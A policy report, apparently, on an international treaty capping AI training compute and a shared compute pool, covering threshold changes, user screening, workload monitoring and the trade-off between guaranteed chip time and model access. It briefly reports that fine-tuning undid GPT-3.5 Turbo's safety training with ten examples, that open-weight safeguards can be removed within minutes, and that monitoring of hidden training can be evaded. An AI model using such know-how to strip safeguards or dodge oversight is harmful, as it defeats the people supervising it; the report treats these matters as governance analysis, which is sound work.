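| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 116 days |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 39 or 19 days |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 13 or 3 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4 days or 13 hours |

"Worth" in the table means the computing needed to produce an equally capable model when the cap began. In the last column, the first time is for threefold gains and the second for sixfold gains.

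At the sixfold rate, a legal run after three years would be worth more than twice as much as a 10^26 run at the start. At the threefold rate, legal runs would match that 10^26 run after a little over four years.

Countries with few chips would benefit most from this. A state with a share of 100 chips could train a better model each year without getting more chips. But a cap that was safe at first might not be safe three years later, and the four months that other states had to respond to a stolen pool would have shrunk to a few days at most.

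These rates may be too high for a world with a cap. They come from years when developers could test new methods on more and more chips. A cap would limit the size of those tests, which would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms. Some methods might also work better in very large runs than in runs below the cap. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues mention an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

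They would therefore restrict research as well as computing. Under their draft, any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. This would slow the growth in what a legal run could achieve, but it would also affect the pool's users. A researcher with a promising new way to train a model for a rare language could test it in small runs but would have to wait for the technical body to approve it before doing a larger one.

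### Who would move the cap?

Under most plans, the limits are expected to fall as algorithms improve. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a procedure to lower them over time. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti's draft treaty would have governments review the threshold at least once a year. They also cite the researchers Heim and Koessler, who recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

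To cancel out three years of sixfold annual gains, states would have to lower the ceiling from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. A guaranteed run at the ceiling would then use far fewer chips and still produce a model about as capable as before. The pool could use the spare chip time to give members more runs or to serve finished models to more people.

The inspection threshold would matter more to ordinary users. If it fell by the same proportion, from 10^22 to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, sixteen H100s would reach it in less than an hour. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve thousands of small experiments, so users could face long queues even if the pool had plenty of chips. A treaty that lowered the threshold this far would need faster approval for routine work.

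Raising the cap would cause a different problem, because the pool could do fewer runs at the new cap. A pool of 10,000 H100s can do about 315 runs a year at 10^24 FLOP, but only about 31 at 10^25. If it had promised each of 100 members one run a year at the cap, it could keep that promise to fewer than a third of them. Giving every member a yearly run at the new cap would take about 32,000 H100s, even if the pool did nothing else, and those chips would cost about $1 billion at the 2025 price.

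States with their own large clusters would benefit immediately from a higher cap, and they would probably be the ones deciding on it. In Miotti's plan, MAGIC would set the threshold and be the only laboratory exempt from it, so it could protect its monopoly by keeping the limit lower than safety required. "Intelsat for AGI" does not list threshold changes as major decisions, so the United States could apparently make them with its 52% of the votes. Scher and colleagues would leave the final decision to the United States and China, neither of which would depend on the pool.

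Finke recommends that an agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any party could also leave with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke assumes that the parties are China and the members of NATO, so most countries that would rely on a pool would have no say in these decisions.

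Those countries could ask for a rule that the cap cannot rise until the pool has enough chips to offer its members runs at the new limit. The large states would then have to pay to expand the pool before they could do larger runs on their own clusters. The rule should allow an exception when a country outside the agreement is about to overtake the members, or the large states might withdraw. The pool's funding should continue for several years after the cap ends, because members that had given up their own clusters would need time to build new ones.

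## How could the facility screen what its users run?

A pool that stays below the cap must make sure that no user trains past the limit, and should also refuse to help anyone make a weapon. No facility has yet screened its users for an AI treaty, so the procedure in the table is a sketch that combines the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues with proposals for cloud companies and the rules of existing supercomputers.

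| Step | What the pool needs to know | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and affiliation | The user's name, institution and location, and who controls the institution | The pool's user office |
| Purpose | What the model is for, what data it will learn from and who will receive it | The user office, plus specialists for sensitive subjects |
| Estimate of FLOP | The size of the model, the amount of data and any earlier training | The pool's engineers |
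| Approval | Above 10^22 FLOP, all the training code and data | The treaty's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors |
| Monitoring | Chip time, the number of linked chips and their power use | The engineers and the inspectors |
| Review of the result | The FLOP actually used and, for some projects, the finished model | The engineers, the specialists and the technical body |
| Appeal | The application and the reasons for refusing it | An independent panel |

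*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares checks on who may use compute to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before employees can spend the money. It compares later inspections to tax audits, and argues that a pause on large training runs would need both the checks and the inspections.

### Identity, affiliation and nationality

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) applies an idea from banking to cloud companies, which would record each large customer's name, legal form and proof of incorporation, along with a general account of what the computing was for. They would review the customer again if its use stopped matching that account, and keep records of anyone they turned away.

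A pool could collect the same information fairly easily, since most users would come from a university, ministry or company that could vouch for them. Deciding which answers should lead to a refusal would be harder.

Operators of public supercomputers already have to screen users, mainly because of export controls and sanctions, and their rules differ a great deal. The *Policy Guide* of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee bars applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. About 200 million people live in those countries, and almost none of them work on weapons. OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024) has the same list without Sudan, so a Sudanese scientist might be refused under one document but not the other. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of NERSC, a centre in California, generally permits foreign users but warns that US regulations may exclude citizens of sanctioned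 countries. In 2007 NERSC refused everyone from the five countries listed in OLCF's *Policy Guide* and considered stateless people case by case. The rules of ACCESS (2025), the American sharing scheme, bar users associated with state sponsors of terrorism or with organisations on several government lists.

European centres pay more attention to where people work and log in. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* bases eligibility on the location of the applicant's institution. LUMI's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2026) excludes people affiliated with organisations that operate in sanctioned countries, and forbids users to work from those countries or send results there. The Finnish centre CSC also blocks connections from those countries. NAISS's *Export Control and Sanctions* (2026) requires users of Sweden's national supercomputers to be physically in the EU or certain other countries,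 so a visiting researcher who goes home for the summer may lose access.

Several German centres consider users' citizenship, sometimes together with the purpose of their research. *Exportkontrolle und HPC* (2024), a talk at FAU, the university in Erlangen, lists nine "critical" citizenships, including Chinese and Russian. Ruhr University Bochum admits citizens of restricted countries only with a permit from the federal export office, according to its *Compliance Export Control Regulations*. At the Leibniz centre (LRZ) near Munich, citizens of countries under an arms embargo can qualify by declaring that their research has no military use, according to its *Export Control Regulations End User*.

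The Leibniz rule is the best of these for a pool. Nationality is easy to check but is very weak evidence of what someone will train, and a state that had given up its clusters in return for access could hardly accept a ban on its citizens. Treating Chinese citizenship as grounds for suspicion would make especially little sense under a treaty that China helped to run. But sites in Germany and Finland would have to follow German and Finnish law, so the treaty should require host states to admit any user whom the pool has cleared.

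### Three applications

Suppose three teams apply to use the facility. A university in Senegal wants to train a language model for Wolof and neighbouring languages. The Indonesian health ministry wants to take an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and train it further on medical records and textbooks. A laboratory wants to train a small biology model for vaccine research, but the model could also help someone develop a weapon.

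The pool can check the teams' estimates with a common rule of thumb. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable internal number) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. If the Wolof model has 3 billion parameters and learns from 280 billion tokens, it needs about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Most of that text would have to be in other languages, because so little exists in Wolof. If the ministry's model has 70 billion parameters and learns from 100 billion tokens, it needs 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

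| | Wolof language model | Ministry's medical model | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| H100-hours, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume | 1,400 | 11,700 | 280 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $2,800 | $23,000 | $560 |
| Approval under their draft | None | American and Chinese inspectors | None |
| Further review the pool should add | None | Handling of patient data | Purpose, data and release |

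The Wolof application is easy to screen. Even at top speed, twice the assumed speed, 1,400 H100-hours could yield at most about 10^22 FLOP. The pool can therefore confirm from its booking records, without reading any code, that the run stays below the inspection threshold, and the team could start the same day.

The biology model uses a fifth as much compute, so it falls even further below a FLOP threshold. States could lower the threshold below 10^21, but the Wolof team would then need the inspectors' approval too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research by Puri that similarly concludes that models far below the usual thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

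Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would not stop the biology model on other grounds either. It permits and even encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, as long as the research does not lead towards superintelligence. The pool therefore has to review a project's purpose and data separately from its FLOP. A biosecurity specialist should consider what the model would learn to do, whether the data would help someone make a weapon, whether the laboratory has proper safety oversight, and who would receive the finished model. Most biology projects would pass quickly. For this one, the specialist might ask the team to leave out some data or keep the model on the pool's machines.

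Operators of existing supercomputers leave much of this judgement to users. Users at Bochum and the Leibniz centre sign a promise not to share results that could be used for purposes such as biological weapons. OLCF's *Policy Guides* make project leaders responsible for knowing whether their work produces export-controlled data. But scientists may not recognise the danger, or may lie about it. *Export Control*, from the Göttingen research computing centre GWDG, classifies projects as civil or military. A project to train a model for vaccine research would presumably count as civil, whatever else the model could do.

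Projects also change after approval. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies could ask customers to declare the nature of each sufficiently large job, as well as their general plans. Project leaders at OLCF must report any change in the scope of their work so that the laboratory can reconsider its export-control decision. A pool should require both these declarations and reports of changes in scope.

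### Inspectors and the list of approved methods

The American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present for the ministry's run and approve it in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or ask for changes. The inspectors also check the code against the list of approved methods, which Scher and colleagues call the AI Technique Whitelist. These methods include model design, how training adjusts the model's parameters, and how developers choose or generate data. The technical body can approve small changes in advance, and the ministry must report any it makes.

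The list also helps enforce the ban on research towards superintelligence. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized run, they would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

An ordinary medical model can use well-known methods, so the list should cause the ministry little trouble. The number of applications is a bigger problem. If a pool of 10,000 H100s did only runs of the ministry's size, it would complete about 20 a day, and inspectors would have to review the code and data for each one. The draft lets the technical body give whole classes of work, such as medical technology, a presumption of approval. The pool's members should ask for the same treatment for adapting models to local languages.

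### What monitoring can measure

Once a job starts, the pool's own records show how many chips it is using, for how long, and how they are connected. Multiplying the chip time by the chips' top speed gives the most FLOP the job could have used, so the pool can stop it before that figure passes the job's limit.

Telling training from inference takes other evidence, such as power use. In a large training run, the chips alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use is less regular when the chips run inference for many users.

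In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine routine readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their program separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, without reading code, data or models. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training, so a pool with 1,000 inference jobs a day might get 30 false alarms a day.

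A pool can rely on these readings to monitor its users because they don't control the underlying machine. An inspector who distrusts the pool's operator or the host state needs a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings.

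One power meter for a whole data centre would be simpler to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a detector using such a meter could catch at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Other work with a similar pattern of power use also triggered the detector.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that compares a chip's current with recordings of the work its operator declared. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but at that rate, a pool of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine the signals from chips working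 on the same job. When Kimpson left one permitted kind of work out of the recordings, the method flagged all of it. Researchers often try new kinds of work, so the method is probably better suited to chips that serve finished models than to chips used for research.

Users and operators can evade some of this monitoring. Even when it works perfectly, it only detects that training is happening, and most of the pool's users would be training openly. The facility couldn't tell from a power meter whether a user was training a Wolof language model or a dangerous biology model.

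Ansari rates 20 tools for governing AI hardware by how ready they are. The table gives the ones most relevant to a pool.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Tools |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Usage and billing records; classifying jobs when users cooperate; rough power monitoring; on-site inspection; closing accounts |
| Near-term | Identity checks that work across providers; locating chips with software; classifying jobs when users try to disguise them |
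| Needs research | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters on chips; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; confidential computing for treaty checks |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed digitally |

The four experiments came after Ansari's assessment and fill some of its gaps, such as the lack of published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. But three of them used only small numbers of real chips, and the fourth used none. FLOP counters that resist tampering are much further away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years before enough chips would have them. A pool that opened soon would have to rely on its records, simple sensors and people in the building.

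Users could lose their access if monitoring is poor. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators must switch off their chips if the technical body decides it cannot verify what the chips are doing. A guarantee of computing time would therefore need to include money for inspectors and sensors.

### Patient records, trade secrets and government work

Inspectors can't judge training data without seeing it, but patients expect their records to stay private. The draft provides for supervised access with logs and protection against copying, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. These safeguards are sensible, but Indonesian law might still forbid foreign officials to read the records, and the technical body can refuse a run if it doesn't get enough access. The treaty could let the ministry remove names from the records first and then show inspectors a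 random sample.

A company would worry more about its model. The technical body can ask for copies of it during training and at the end, and it shares information about declared runs with the United States and China, where the company's largest competitors are likely to be. The treaty could require those copies to stay on the pool's machines.

Governments with their own data centres would get better terms for secret work. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sites sensitive for national security. A state with no cluster would have to run its government's work in the pool, where two foreign powers would monitor it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treating sites differently could weaken the agreement if states thought it unfair.

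The pool's staff could also see a lot. At Idaho National Laboratory, the system administrators, all US citizens, can open users' files, according to INL's *High Performance Computing*. A pool could hire administrators from several countries and log what they open. Keeping users from seeing one another's secrets is more routine. Under OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules*, sensitive and open projects can run on shared machines at the same time, with restricted access to each part.

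Confidential computing could reduce how much of a user's job anyone has to see. The hardware keeps the job's code and data in a protected area that is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner, and it can produce a signed report about what ran there. In principle, the ministry could prove that its training stayed below the FLOP limit without showing anyone a patient's record. Nvidia's H100 already has a version of this, designed for cloud customers who share machines.

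It would not yet be enough for the ministry. A 2025 design study that Ansari cites found that Nvidia's version did not support jobs on several chips at once, and the ministry's run would take 16 months on one H100. Nvidia planned to add that support, so newer chips may have it. The protection is also much weaker against someone with physical control of the chips, such as a host state. The hardware can't determine whether a dataset is dangerous, so a specialist would still have to review the data for the biology model. The hardware could then confirm that the laboratory used only the reviewed data.

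Power monitoring doesn't require access to users' files, but very precise measurements can still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to recover details of a model's design and even users' text. Their own detector worked almost as well when they cut the measuring rate by a factor of 256, so a treaty could limit inspectors to slower sensors.

### Results and appeals

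After each run, the pool's engineers would compare the chip time used with the estimate and update the model's record of total FLOP. The Wolof model could then leave the pool. The biology model should stay until specialists have tested it, because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities from its code and data. If the technical body saw worrying abilities in the ministry's model during training, it could pause that run or every run of the same type, including those of other teams.

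The draft's article on training gives users no way to appeal a refusal. States commit to a process for settling disputes, but the Senegalese university would first have to persuade its government to take up the case. Researchers can directly ask the technical body to clarify or change which research is forbidden. Every party has a representative in the division that handles those requests, but the United States and China can veto its decisions.

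A pool could handle its own refusals better. Its user office should give written reasons within a few days and say what change would make the project acceptable. A panel whose members had not handled the application could then hear an appeal within two weeks. If some of the reasons were too dangerous to disclose, as they might be for the biology model, the panel should still see them in full. The pool should also publish its refusal rate for each country every year, so that members could see if it was rejecting one nationality unusually often.

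Refusals by the American or Chinese inspectors would be harder to overturn, because neither government is likely to let a panel overrule it on safety. Both might accept appeals on questions of fact, such as whether a method is on the approved list or whether the FLOP count is correct. The treaty could also treat a run as approved if the inspectors gave no reasons for refusing it by a fixed deadline.

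### Equal treatment

A researcher in Dakar could reasonably object to explaining a project to foreign officials while a company in California trained whatever it liked on its own chips. The pool's defenders could reply that a cap would also end the company's freedom to do that. Inspectors would monitor every large cluster continuously, and a run above the inspection threshold would need the same approval in California as in the pool. Scher and colleagues expect that large data centres with a history of frontier training might need more monitoring than others.

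That reply is right about large runs, but it doesn't cover the pool's extra checks on small ones. The company could train the biology model on its own chips without explaining its purpose to anyone, because the run would fall below the inspection threshold. A laboratory that depended on the pool would have to justify the same model to a specialist. This would be unfair to the laboratory, and anyone with private chips could still train a dangerous model. The treaty should require a review of dangerous biology work at every monitored cluster, whoever owns it. For other work below the threshold, the pool should ask its users for no more than commercial cloud companies must ask theirs.

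## Is it better to guarantee raw compute or access to finished models?

Most people who use AI never train a model, so a pool could avoid much of this screening by offering finished models instead of chips. Dennis and colleagues say leading AI states could share three things with other countries: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. The resources include compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods, and a large supply of one is worth much less without the others.

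Money is the most flexible option, because a government can spend it on chip time, model use, or something unrelated to AI. But promises of money have a poor record. Dennis and colleagues mention that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Money also helps only if somebody is willing to sell. If a cap or an export ban stopped sales, a government would need a right to the chips or models themselves.

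### Five forms of access

| Form | What users can change | What the supplier can see or switch off | Cost to the user | Main misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | Everything, up to the cap | Sees chip use and can stop any job | About $2 per H100-hour, plus engineers | Training a small but dangerous model |
| Platform with ready-made tools | Data, settings and applications | Sees more of each job and can withdraw tools | Chip time plus the provider's charges, but fewer engineers | The same, though easier to notice |
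| Remote use of a leading model | Instructions, and sometimes a little further training | Can see every request and cut off a user or a country at once | A fee for each use, and no chips | Harmful requests, which the supplier can filter |
| Copy hosted in the user's country | Whatever the licence allows | Depends on the contract and on who holds the keys | A licence and local chips | Theft of the model |
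| Downloadable weights | Everything, including the safeguards | Nothing | Chips and engineers, usually with no licence fee | Removing the safeguards |

A team could use a platform with ready-made tools to adapt a listed model to Wolof without hiring anyone to manage the chips. The pool's staff could check the work more easily because they would already know the tools.

Remote use is the only form in the table that requires no chips on the user's side, but it does require a reliable internet connection, which about a third of the world's people lack. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues estimated that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface (API) cost $18 a month, or about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. The developer can make misuse harder by filtering requests and closing accounts, but this protection weakens if customers may also train the model further.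 Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own API with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

A hosted copy would suit a health ministry that can't send patient records abroad. The developer would install the model, perhaps encrypted, on machines in the country, and the ministry's requests would never cross the border. To guard against theft by someone with access to the machines, the developer might make the copy fetch a new digital key every month. But the developer could then switch off the hosted copy by withholding a key, almost as easily as it could switch off a remote one, so a government should find out who controls the keys before it pays for the chips.

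Nobody can switch off weights that a user has downloaded, and the user can train them further on private data, but running or training them still takes hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests of ability. In September, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model, at 60% of its price. The best that fitted on a single server scored ten points below that closed model, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below.

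The largest open models need more than one server. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep a cluster of up to sixteen H100s outside the monitored system. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they could just about run Ergo, the leading American open model, for a modest number of users.

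Maintenance and deployment are obstacles, as well as hardware. Mozilla reports a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24% maintenance and 23% deployment. A small state that downloaded a model would need people to keep it running, and a pool could employ one team to do this for all its members.

Downloadable weights allow the most misuse. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes, and no one can recall downloaded copies afterwards. But Gomes argues that restricting open models can backfire if users have no supervised alternative, because they turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. A monitored cloud with subsidised access would keep more users under supervision. A pool that ran open models for its members would be such a service,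 and its staff could at least see who was using which model.

### What $1 million a year buys

At $2 an hour, $1 million rents 500,000 H100-hours, enough to run 57 chips for a year. The price of model use is harder to state because it depends on the model and the task. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate the cost of reaching a given score on several tests, including a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model that got 75% of the exam's answers right cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

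| Use of the $1 million | Amount |
|---|---|
| New models at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling | 1.8 |
| Further training of existing models, up to the 10^23 FLOP limit | 18 rounds |
| Models like the ministry's medical model | 43 |
| Models like the Wolof language model | About 360 |
| Science questions at the January 2025 price | 3.3 million |
| Science questions at the mid-2026 price | 2.5 billion |

The training figures use the speed that Scher and colleagues assume and exclude failed runs and salaries. In a country of 20 million people, 2.5 billion questions a year is 125 per person.

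But exam questions are short, and a model does far more work when it reads a long contract or spends an hour writing software. Roodman and Bye call their tests an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. If a typical task cost a thousand times as much as one exam question, the same money would pay for 2.5 million tasks, or one for every eight people. That would still be useful, but it would not be enough to give every office a capable AI assistant.

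The state could also spend the money on chips and run an open model itself. To match the price of $0.0004 a question, each H100 would have to answer 5,000 questions an hour, day and night. A commercial provider can keep its chips busy by serving customers in many time zones, whereas one country's chips would be half idle while its people slept. A pool with members on several continents would have the same advantage.

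For ordinary questions, buying model use is probably cheaper than renting chips. Chip time is better value for models that no supplier sells, such as one that speaks the country's languages well or has learned from its medical records. One round of further training at the legal limit would cost about $56,000 of the $1 million, and the state could spend the rest on running the resulting model.

### Why the guarantee should not be a fixed number of answers

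Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Mozilla found that the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or only threefold a year. The age of the model probably explains some of the gap, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

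Suppose a treaty guaranteed a state 2.5 billion answers a year at the level of the science exam. The supplier would spend $1 million in the first year. Models reached that level almost two years ago, so the slower rate seems right. At that rate, the supplier would spend about $210,000 in the second year and $45,000 in the third. It would be keeping its promise, but what it provided would be worth less each year. A fixed budget would serve the state better, as would a right to use the best available model up to a fixed share of its capacity.

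Hours on a particular chip lose value too. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. A pool that expects its members mostly to run models should choose chips that do this well, even if other chips would train models faster.

### How a cap changes the choice

Without a cap, a country that relies on open models doesn't have to wait long for one as good as today's best. Raschka compared models on a common scale on 3 December 2026. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These gaps are between public models, so the lag behind companies' private models may be longer. Epoch AI and Mozilla both put the average lag at about four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months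 behind on cyber* found a longer lag for skills in hacking and cyber defence.

If states stopped larger training runs tomorrow, the 93-day gap could grow to years. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on Raschka's scale, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. Without a cap, another developer would probably train an open model that reached 368 within a few months. Under the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, that developer might not have enough compute. Claude Fable 5.2 would then remain one of the most capable models anyone could legally use, and permission to use it would become much more valuable.

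Prices could move in either direction. Today they fall steeply for last year's level of performance, but each new best model sells at a premium. If the best model stayed the same for years, competition could eventually make it cheap for everyone. But the treaty would prevent newcomers from training an equally good model, so a few companies with old, very large models might be able to keep their prices high. Even now, a steady fall is not certain. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, more than doubled some of its prices in August 2026, according to Mozilla.

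Raw compute would keep much of its value under a cap because users could still adapt and run existing models. A state with 100 H100s could do the largest permitted round of further training in under 12 days and use the chips to serve the model for the rest of the year. It would depend heavily on open weights. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on an ordinary gaming chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, so even a state with little hardware would have a useful model to run.

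Raw compute would also gain value as training methods improved, because a training run within the cap would produce a better model each year. A state that had accepted only remote access to finished models might later regret it, because neighbours with chips could train good models of their own.

A treaty would also have to settle whether developers could keep releasing model weights. Governments that feared secret training would have some reason to stop the releases, since anyone with a small hidden cluster could train a downloaded model further. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A later ban would not remove existing copies, so a pool should store the best open models at several of its sites before a cap takes effect.

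### Model access as a reward for joining

William MacAskill's plan for Forethought would offer "cheap restricted API access" to countries outside the joint project that agree not to train frontier models. These countries would also get free shares, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal the project's models or race against it.

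Monitored access is an attractive reward for a supplier to offer. The model already exists, so serving another user takes only the chip time needed to answer their questions. At the exam price, $100 million a year would buy 100 countries 2.5 billion answers each. The supplier can watch for misuse, and it can offer only an older model or one built for a single purpose, such as medicine. Dennis and colleagues point out that an API can restrict how far users modify a model. A supplier that gave away chips or weights would have much less control over how they were used.

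Access to finished models also helps to enforce the agreement, because the supplier can end it when a country breaks the rules. But the supplier can also end it quickly for other reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", as The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic had no way to admit only US citizens, so it cut off every customer in the world, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). This was the first time any government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

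Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 again, but only to some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). On the same day OpenAI gave a new model only a limited release (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Anthropic was evidently selling Fable 5 again by August, since Mozilla's price comparison from that month includes it.

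No customer had to break a rule for this to happen. Anthropic believed the government acted after learning that people could "jailbreak" Fable 5 (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). A country could have kept every promise in a treaty and still lost the model overnight because of a flaw somebody else discovered. The order also applied to America's allies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to plan for business continuity after the episode. A health ministry that uses an AI system in its clinics would need to do the same.

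Defenders of remote access could fairly reply that customers had other models to turn to, although a government that can restrict one of its companies can restrict them all. They could also reply that a treaty would oblige the supplier to continue. That obligation would help in an ordinary dispute, but it would probably not have stopped an order that the government justified by national security. Even if a ruling had gone against the United States some months later, customers would have had no access to the restricted model in the meantime.

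A host state could cut off chip time just as suddenly, but if the pool has sites in several countries, a member with its own copies of open models could move them to another site. A leading closed model usually has one owner, under one government. Raw compute is therefore the better guarantee, even though model access will often be more useful from day to day.

### Combining the two

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a bargain that includes both compute and models. States would accept binding rules for the most powerful systems, those trained with more than about 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. In return, countries would get a share in regional compute pools, help with adapting open models, and open models funded by development banks as public goods. Stauffacher would negotiate the rules and the access together because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar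 promise to share peaceful technology, and many countries in the Global South think that promise was not kept. For the same reason, Stauffacher says the access has to be "real, funded, and early".

The design fits a pool well because each part makes the others more useful. A state with a guaranteed share of 100 H100s would have 876,000 chip-hours a year. Training one new model at the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues would use 278,000 hours, and the largest permitted round of further training on an open model would use 28,000. The remaining 570,000 hours would keep 65 chips running finished models all year. If each chip answered 5,000 exam questions an hour, the state would get about 2.85 billion answers without needing anyone's permission to use a closed model.

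The treaty could then add access to a leading closed model as the reward for complying with the cap. If the supplier withdrew that access, the state's clinics and schools would switch to an open model on the pool's chips. They would notice the difference, particularly after several years of a cap, but they could keep operating. The treaty could make the switch easier by requiring several months' notice of withdrawal, except in an emergency.

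A bolder treaty would require the owner to deposit an encrypted copy of the closed model with the pool. Several states would each hold part of the key, and they could unlock the copy only if the owner broke its promise to provide access. This adapts MacAskill's idea of dividing keys to keep a model locked. The owner would run a real risk of theft, so governments would probably agree to this only for older models whose abilities no longer worried them.

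Members should also be able to choose their own mix of chip time and model use. Dennis and colleagues expect some countries to want resources and others to prefer subsidised models. The pool could let each state exchange part of its chip time for model use every year, at a published rate. A country with few AI researchers might take nearly all of its share as model use at first and switch to chip time as it trained more people. It should still have to keep enough chip time to run one good open model for its essential services as a fallback.

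## Would pooled compute meet the Global South's demands or leave it dependent?

A pool that provided chip time and use of models would meet part of what poorer countries want from AI. Their governments have also asked to own infrastructure, keep their data at home and help write the rules, and a pool can do less to meet those demands. Official statements from 2026 are good evidence of what governments want. The evidence on whether a pool would leave them dependent is thinner and comes from national programmes, small partnerships and calculations.

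### What governments have asked for

The broadest requests come from the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks at the UN together with China. In May, Uruguay delivered the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) in New York. The members insisted that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies" and called for affordable access to data, computing resources and foundational models. They also objected to measures that restrict the flow of technology. They probably had export controls in mind, but a cap on training would also restrict that flow.

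In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the G77 and China predicted that the next divide would be over "access to the capacity to shape technology". They set four priorities: permanent support for capacity-building, funding through the voluntary options in Guterres's financing report, practical projects arising from the Dialogue, and better coordination within the UN. They did not list a shared computing facility. Civil society groups in the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance made a more direct request, calling for investment in "global public compute" in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

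Rich and poor states also disagree about the price of technology. The G77 and China have asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", which means at a discount. The UN General Assembly settled for "mutually agreed terms" in resolution 78/311, which leave the owner free to refuse.

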